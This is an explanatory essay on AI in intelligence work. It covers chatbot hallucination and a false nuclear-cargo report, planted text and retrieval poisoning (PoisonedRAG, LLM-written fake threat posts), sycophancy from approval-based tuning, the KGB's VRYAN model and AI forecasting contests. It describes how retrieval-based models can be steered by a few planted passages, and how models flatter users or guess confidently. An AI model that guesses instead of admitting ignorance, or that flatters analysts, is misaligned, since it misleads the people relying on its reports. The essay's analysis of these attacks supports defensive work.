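A language model writes an answer one piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the question and the words so far, then picks one and repeats the process. If q is the question, the probability of an answer of n words is

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

No term in this product measures truth. True statements often get high probabilities anyway, because the training data repeat them in many forms. The model is more likely to be wrong about facts that appear in the data rarely or never, such as what is inside a particular container.

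Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps. Dairies, chip factories and uranium enrichment plants all use them. If the question also mentions Iran and a Chinese ship, much of the related text in the training data will be about nuclear smuggling, and "for centrifuges" becomes a likely way to finish the sentence. The manifest gives no grounds for it. (This is an invented example, since the real cargo is unknown.)

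The wrong answer is also as well written as a right one. Models learn grammar and an expert tone from billions of sentences, so they write just as fluently when they lack the facts. A human colleague who was guessing about the pumps would probably hesitate or be vague, but a reader of the chatbot's answer gets no such hint.

Developers train models further after this stage, and could in principle teach them to admit ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is always better than nothing. If a wrong answer instead cost k points, the average would be

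expected score = p − k(1 − p),

and guessing would pay only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. A commander about to board a Chinese ship would want a far higher penalty, but the developers chose the scoring long before anyone asked about the ship.

### How often leading models guess

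The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the same firm, gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the other three. The table's last column is a calculation for imaginary models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly.

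| Model | Guesses when it lacks the correct answer | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if 60 are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

Guessing rates vary enormously among models released within months of each other, which suggests that frequent guessing is largely a result of how developers train models and not an unavoidable property of the technology. An organisation choosing a chatbot for analysts could reasonably give this rate more weight than overall ability, but it should consider both, because the number of errors also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 90 correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest makes about six errors, while one that answers 40 correctly and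 guesses on 11 per cent of the rest makes about seven.

Nobody has identified the chatbot in the ship case, so none of this gives its error rate. The test also asks for facts from memory, whereas the analyst gave the chatbot intelligence to interpret. Having the documents usually helps, but a model can still draw conclusions that a manifest doesn't support.

Nuclear cargoes, like couriers, are so rare that even if a chatbot rarely guessed and had a low false alarm rate, most of its alarms would be false unless the analyst already had good independent reasons to suspect the ship. The strength of those reasons may matter more than the choice of chatbot, but none of the accounts describes them.

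### How a finished report hides where a claim came from

The analyst used AI a second time to put the chatbot's answer in the standard layout of an intelligence report, a format that decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to Ynet.

That habit is sensible when the layout takes effort to produce. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to find a source for each sentence, and is likely to notice a sentence that has none. Software can produce a report with the right headings and a confident summary even if nobody has looked for sources, so the layout is then a poor measure of how carefully the report was prepared.

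Mixing the sources makes the gap harder to see. A report might accurately state that the ship carries vacuum pumps and that a secret intercept names the buyer, and then conclude that the pumps are for centrifuges. A reader who sees the reference to the intercept may assume that someone overheard the buyer talking about centrifuges, when only the chatbot made that connection.

A false report can also seem to be confirmed when another unit repeats it. Suppose a commander thinks the odds of a nuclear cargo are 1 to 9, and a report of this kind is normally nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The report raises the odds to even, or 50 per cent. If a second unit then summarizes the same report and the commander mistakes the summary for independent evidence, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, although the commander has no new information. A chatbot that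 searches government files could make this worse by retrieving the first report as a source for the next.

Human review eventually caught the error, so the case is evidence for checking as well as against chatbots. But the review came after planes had reportedly taken off. Someone who compared the conclusion with the manifest before the report went out might have found the error in an afternoon, before a boarding party was waiting.

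According to Ornedo, one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". AI can also speed up good analysis. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August that AI-enabled intelligence lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports turn out right or wrong, and an error rate can't be estimated from his statement or from one near miss.

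### False text planted for machines

Bradley also warned that opponents with simple AI tools are undermining confidence in digital information. None of CNN's sources suggested that anyone had planted false information about the ship. But anyone who can publish could mislead a chatbot that draws on public material. A smuggler could post descriptions that make an illegal cargo seem harmless, and a government that wanted to embarrass the United States could make a harmless cargo look suspicious.

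*False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025), by Samaneh Shafee, Alysson Bessani and Pedro Ferreira, studies this problem in systems that gather intelligence on computer attacks. These systems collect posts from social networks, forums and blogs, use a classifier to select those about real threats, and extract details that help defenders recognise an attack. The researchers used language models to write fake posts and examined three ways of using them. Evasion gets a fake past the classifier as if it were a genuine report. Flooding sends so many fakes that the useful reports are hard to find. Poisoning gets fakes into the data on which the classifier later retrains. The paper concentrates on evasion because the other two depend on it.

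Flooding a classifier with fake posts can ruin it without causing it to miss any genuine ones. Suppose a classifier passes on 250 posts a day, of which 200 are genuine, a precision of 80 per cent. If an opponent adds 2,000 fakes a day and half get through, analysts receive 1,250 posts and precision falls to 16 per cent. They still receive all 200 genuine posts, but must read through more than 1,000 false ones to find them.

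An attacker who knows the question needs far fewer texts. A chatbot connected to a store of documents first searches for passages that resemble the question, then uses the few best matches to write its answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues wrote false passages that closely matched chosen questions. Adding five of these passages per question to stores of millions of texts produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the store offered little protection because the chatbot used only the best matches. The attacker must still guess roughly what an analyst will ask, but a question such as "what is this ship carrying?" would be easy to guess.

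The evidence is more mixed on whether propaganda already influences public chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. It found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. The network had published millions of articles but had few human readers, and NewsGuard argued that the articles were aimed at AI systems.

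Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested that argument in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found little support for it. In their test, 5 per cent of the chatbots' answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly while warning that the claims were disputed. NewsGuard's results probably differed largely because of its questions. It chose claims it knew the network had spread, and it wrote some of its prompts to draw out the falsehood, as a malicious user might. Both tests used chatbots that newer models have since replaced.

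Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures to data voids, which are subjects that propaganda sites have covered and reliable sources haven't. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary users, since most questions have good coverage, but less so for intelligence analysts. A few planted pages could be the only information available on a subject like an obscure freighter's cargo.

### When analysts' approval is the measure of success

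A system can also mislead analysts without any opponent's involvement if its developers tune it to what analysts like. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues this in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*. He focuses mainly on recommenders, which are programs that choose reports for each analyst without waiting for a search.

A recommender needs some sign of which reports were valuable, and the cheapest signs are clicks and ratings. But people tend to open and approve of reports that fit what they already think. Suppose analysts open 60 per cent of the reports that support their view and 40 per cent of those that contradict it. If s is the share of supporting reports on the screen, and the program fills each day's list in proportion to the previous day's clicks, then

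new s = 0.6s / [0.6s + 0.4(1 − s)].

The share rises from 50 per cent to 60 per cent after one day, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. By then, the analysts' modest preference has removed almost all contrary evidence from the list. Real recommenders keep more variety, so the drift would be slower.

Stray points to another feedback loop, which social media lacks. Analysts help decide what an intelligence service collects. If the program shows them mostly one side, they may ask for more collection on that side, and the contrary evidence will then be missing from the files as well as from what the program shows. Israeli officers who thought Hamas was deterred did something similar without a recommender when they stopped intercepting its hand-held radios.

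Stray reasons from research on commercial recommenders, and no public case shows an intelligence system going wrong in this way. But a chatbot has. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

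A chatbot may also agree too readily with an analyst's suspicions about a ship. The question "Could this cargo be for a nuclear programme?" invites agreement more than "What are the likely uses of this cargo?" does. The analyst's question in the ship case is not public, so its wording is only a possible cause of the false report.

Stray proposes regularly measuring quality in a way that doesn't depend on clicks or approval. Intelligence services already have scales for grading a report's rigour, and he suggests having skilled people grade a sample of what the system recommends. Managers could use the grades to monitor average performance. Developers could also train a second model to predict the grades and use its predictions to help choose which reports to recommend. Social media companies already use user surveys in both ways.

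He acknowledges that skilled graders are expensive and will produce few grades. Grading a random sample of 200 reports is enough to estimate the share of good ones to within about seven percentage points, but predicting the grade of each new report requires many more. A harder problem is that graders may share the analysts' assumptions. In the summer of 2023, a panel of senior Israeli officers might well have marked down the warnings about Hamas's plan as imaginary. It would help to grade the sources and reasoning separately from the conclusion, and to revisit old reports once the outcome is known.

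### The rules for American analysts

The scales Stray has in mind follow rules that American agencies adopted after human analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives, and separate what the intelligence shows from what they assume or infer. Directive 206 requires them to cite the sources for their analysis so that readers can trace its claims.

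The current public versions were written before analysts had chatbots, but their principles are easy enough to apply to them. "The manifest lists vacuum pumps" is information, and "the pumps are for centrifuges" is a judgement. A chatbot's answer cannot serve as a source for the judgement because it only reworks other material. The analyst would have to cite that material and defend the inference. As CNN's sources described it, the ship report would almost certainly have failed this test. But it is unclear whether the report counted as an analytic product. Intelligence services also circulate raw reports, which pass on what a source provided, and a chatbot's inference in that format would be even more misleading.

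The Biden administration's framework for using AI in national security, issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, had a more specific rule. It barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, a decision the three senators criticised in their letter, according to IANS. Even the framework's rule might not have covered the ship report, because an analyst could argue that the report rested partly on intercepts. A requirement to mark any conclusion that came from AI would leave less doubt about whether it applied.

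Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles still require military AI to be traceable and reliable. But CNN reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. In his AI strategy, published in January, Pete Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic obstacles. People can easily mistake verification for such an obstacle, because it slows down every report but is useful only for the few that are wrong.

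The senators want tradecraft standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, just as existing standards have not eliminated human errors. A more realistic rule would require a second person to trace each important claim back to an original document before a report could support the use of force. At an hour a report, this would add little work, since few reports are used to send armed men towards a ship.

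Investigators will also need to know what the analyst asked and what the chatbot answered. According to Wilkinson, the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI output as a record if they rely on it for decisions or official business, but lets each agency decide when use for personal convenience becomes official. An analyst's first question about a manifest could count as either. If nobody kept the exchange, the inspectors general may not be able to tell whether the nuclear claim first appeared in the intelligence, the question or the answer.

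## Forecasting what governments will do

A government's leaders may not have decided whether to start a war next year, so nobody can check the answer in the way that someone could have checked the Chinese ship's cargo by opening its containers. Intelligence services used computers on such questions long before machine learning became common, and one Soviet attempt shows that a careful calculation can rest on a bad guess about people.

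### VRYAN, the KGB's measure of the danger of war

Around 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began running a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It was meant to warn Soviet leaders when the United States might be tempted to strike first. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that the government later declassified in part.

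Military and economic specialists built VRYAN around some 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The program reduced all this to one number for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. The review doesn't give the formula, but a simple version would be

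R = 100 × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ),

where sᵢ and uᵢ are the Soviet and American values of element i, and wᵢ is its weight.

VRYAN did not learn from data, so it was not machine learning. The review doesn't explain how the weights were chosen, but the specialists presumably set them by hand. There had never been a surprise nuclear attack, so a program had no examples from which to learn the warning signs.

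| Soviet strength (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | Safe, with a margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the KGB would tell leaders that it could not guarantee the country's security |

### Strength as a sign of intentions

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. Their model measured only strength, but because of this assumption they treated its results as a warning about American intentions.

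Slow Soviet economic growth can be enough to make such an index produce a warning of nuclear attack, even if nobody's plans have changed. Suppose the index starts at 60, and Soviet strength then grows by 1 per cent a year while American strength grows by 3 per cent. The index reaches 45 after about 15 years and falls below 40 after about 21.

The assumption came partly from the Soviet experience of the Second World War. Germany's invasion in June 1941 surprised Stalin despite many warnings, and the KGB reportedly based VRYAN's elements on the factors it considered decisive in that war. Soviet military doctrine also held that the side that launched its missiles first would have an overwhelming advantage. The KGB may well have assumed that the Americans reasoned the same way.

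More recent history suggested the opposite. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union. This is only one case, and a cautious planner could have attributed it to luck. But a model fitted to it would have given superiority less weight as a sign of attack than the KGB did, so learning from the past might have helped here.

### How the model may have fed the alarm

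KGB officials were at first fairly optimistic that technological progress would improve the Soviet position, but the readings got worse. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, received monthly reports based on them. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a scientific-looking number would have appealed to them. According to one partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of its reading falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the readings, and it was unclear to the board how much the model had influenced the Politburo's thinking.

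The collection of intelligence for VRYAN probably did more to spread alarm. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made watching for signs of an American attack the service's top priority. Its officers abroad had to monitor airfields, officials, and even the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Some officers thought the requirements were poorly conceived because of rushed deadlines. Gold moves for many reasons, so an officer told to look for such signs will find some. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they passed on, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Those reports then gave Moscow a reason to request more.

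### How real the war scare was

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The analysts dismissed the leaders' statements to the contrary as propaganda.

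The board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been genuine and that the estimates given to the president had understated the risk. Its best evidence is what the Soviet Union did in secret. For example, from 1981 the Soviet navy ordered missile submarines in port to be ready to launch within three to four hours. Such orders strained maintenance crews and had little propaganda value, since the West was not supposed to know about them.

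The board conceded that its confidence came partly from information that analysts did not have in 1984, and it called its account plausible but not final. Many senior KGB specialists apparently had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer was cover for an attack. There is good evidence that the leadership really feared falling behind and being caught unprepared, but the evidence that it expected an attack that November is much weaker.

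The board's criticism of the American analysts holds whichever side is right. It warned that analysts who aim for one strong conclusion tend to expect tomorrow to be like today and to assume that opponents think as they do. Americans knew they were not going to start a war, so they found it hard to believe that anyone in Moscow feared one. They misjudged their opponent much as the KGB did, although the KGB used a computer model and they did not.

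The board wanted analysts to set out several explanations and weight each by its probability and by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the chance of genuine fear at 10 per cent and the chance of propaganda at 90 per cent. If ignoring genuine fear were 100 times as dangerous as ignoring propaganda, the less likely explanation would still deserve 11 times as much weight.

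### Brenner's argument and the missiles in Cuba

Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argued in April 2026 that better AI will not end surprise. Secretive countries such as North Korea yield little data. Developers can fill gaps with synthetic data, but this data imitates the past. Even complete data would not be enough, because the same situation can lead to several futures and small measurement errors grow over time. Governments also react to each other, unlike the weather, where "carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining".

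Brenner's main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A dispute in Washington over the risks of spy flights left the United States without U-2 photographs of Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same kind of error.

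It was human analysts who made it, though, so the example can't show that machines would do worse. A purely statistical method might even have been less certain. An old rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n years as

P(next year) = 1 / (n + 2).

Seventeen years without Soviet missiles abroad, counting from 1945, would give about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba. That estimate is crude, but a chance of that size would have been a good reason to resume the flights.

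John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. It was installing anti-aircraft missiles there, and he thought they must be meant to protect something valuable. Precedent was little help, so he had to consider what the Soviet leaders were trying to do. Today's language models can follow such an argument, since they learn from text in which people explain each other's motives. It is harder to say whether they would think of it before photographs showed the nuclear missiles.

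Brenner also points out that a good forecast is useless to a leader who has already made up his mind. This limits what any adviser, human or machine, can achieve. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not dare cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Brenner is surely right that surprises will continue, but that doesn't show how AI compares with people at forecasting. The best evidence comes from public contests, where results have changed quickly. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) describes a test in which the language model GPT-4 did worse than a crowd of human forecasters.

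In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026), and another AI system came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). The Cup has only about fifty questions, some on matters such as an American attack on Iran, so luck can affect who wins. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasters can only be ranked against each other, because even a perfect record shows little skill if the questions were easy.

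Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is essentially

100 × ln(b / h),

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave. The last column of the table uses this formula to translate the scores, as if every question were of this type.

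| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Probability that bots gave to actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. This implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be somewhat better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, a better showing than the team result suggests. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so the results apply only to the best bots.

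The leading bots are usually language models combined with software that searches for current information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) credits their success to the amount of research they can do, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he had been sceptical a year earlier. His explanation weakens one part of Brenner's argument, because a program that reads today's news is not limited to its training data, although it still interprets the news using what it learned in training.

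*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example that supports Brenner. It reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Past rates of progress were a poor guide to a technology that was changing quickly.

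### What the scores mean

Most other contests use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. If fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

B = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty because, if a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports f, the expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

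ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures accuracy on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record), 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. He describes 68.9 as far from omniscience, though the best possible score may be well below 100 when the future is truly uncertain. For example, a forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of every answer, and right nine times in ten, has a Brier score of 0.09, or only 70 on the index.

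In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but by its own account the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

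Some of its questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. On those questions, a program that copied the market price would have done about as well as the best forecasters. An intelligence service has no such price to copy when it forecasts a secret decision that nobody is betting on.

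Small differences at the top of a contest mean little. On 20 August the leading bot in the Metaculus Cup was 40 points ahead of the best human. A single question could produce that lead, because a forecaster who gives an event that happens a 60 per cent chance throughout scores about 41 points more than one who gives it 40 per cent. De Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches.

### What forecasting contests leave out

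A forecasting contest can only score questions that somebody asks and whose answers soon become public. In the summer of 2023, a question about the next Israeli election would have been an obvious choice, but few people would have thought to ask whether Hamas would cross the Gaza fence in dozens of places at once. AI makes it easy to write and answer thousands of questions, which should help, but somebody would still have to decide which of the many unlikely events deserved attention.

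Contests also usually give every question the same weight. Suppose an invasion is one of fifty questions, and a forecaster gives it a 1 per cent chance when 30 per cent was the sensible estimate. If the invasion happens, the mistake worsens the average Brier score by only about 0.01, which small gains on the other 49 questions could offset. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is harsher and would deduct 340 points for the same mistake, about half the leading bot's total on 20 August. Neither method includes the harm done by being wrong, the second weight the board asked for.

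Deception is a more serious gap. Questions about the Pope's travel plans don't test whether a forecasting program can handle it, because nobody hides those plans to fool the program. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack and then learns that the suspected attacker has sent many officers on leave. If such leave has been four times as common before quiet months as before attacks, the chance falls to 6 per cent. But an attacker who knows this can send officers on leave to hide the plan, and then the news should hardly change the estimate. Some contest questions, such as whether the United States would attack Iran, concern governments with reason to mislead. Organisers could score these separately to find out whether AI does worse on them.

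Ministers also need to know what will happen if they act. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. Even an accurate answer can mislead. Governments tend to send troops where war is already likely, so war may be more common after troops arrive even if the troops help to prevent it. The institute is studying the problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

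Finally, contest forecasts rarely affect what they predict, whereas a warning from an intelligence service may. Suppose the chance of war is a when nobody makes a forecast, and a published forecast f changes it to a + bf. The forecast is accurate only if

f = a / (1 − b).

Suppose the chance of war is 5 per cent if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.8 points because each side arms when it expects war. Publishing 5 per cent then raises the chance to 9 per cent, publishing 9 per cent raises it to about 12, and repeated updates move it towards 25. VRYAN could have had this effect. If a warning deters the attacker instead, a correct warning can look like a false alarm, as may have happened in Israel before October 2023. For example, if the chance without a forecast is 80 per cent and each published point lowers it by one point, publishing 80 per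 cent would reduce the chance to zero, and only a forecast of 40 per cent would be accurate.

### The claim about Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Advocates of AI forecasting sometimes cite Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells its software to governments. According to press accounts, it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine about four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, so the forecast would date from late October 2021.

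The claim may well be true, but there seems to be no public, dated copy of the forecast's exact wording for outsiders to check. The forecast would also have been less of a lead over human analysts than it sounds, because American intelligence officials briefed President Biden on Russian invasion plans that same October, and newspapers were reporting unusual troop movements near Ukraine by the end of the month. The French and German services were more doubtful, partly because they thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm. A program that correctly weighed the troop movements could have been more accurate than those two services without being more accurate than the Americans.

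One correct forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If one forecaster gave Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an 80 per cent chance and another gave it 40, the invasion only doubles the odds that the first had the better method. If a company gives each of ten crises an 80 per cent chance of war and its forecasts are well calibrated, about two should end without war. Rhombus Power's forecasts for the spring of 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew some of them without invading, would be just as informative as its better-known forecast of the 2022 invasion.
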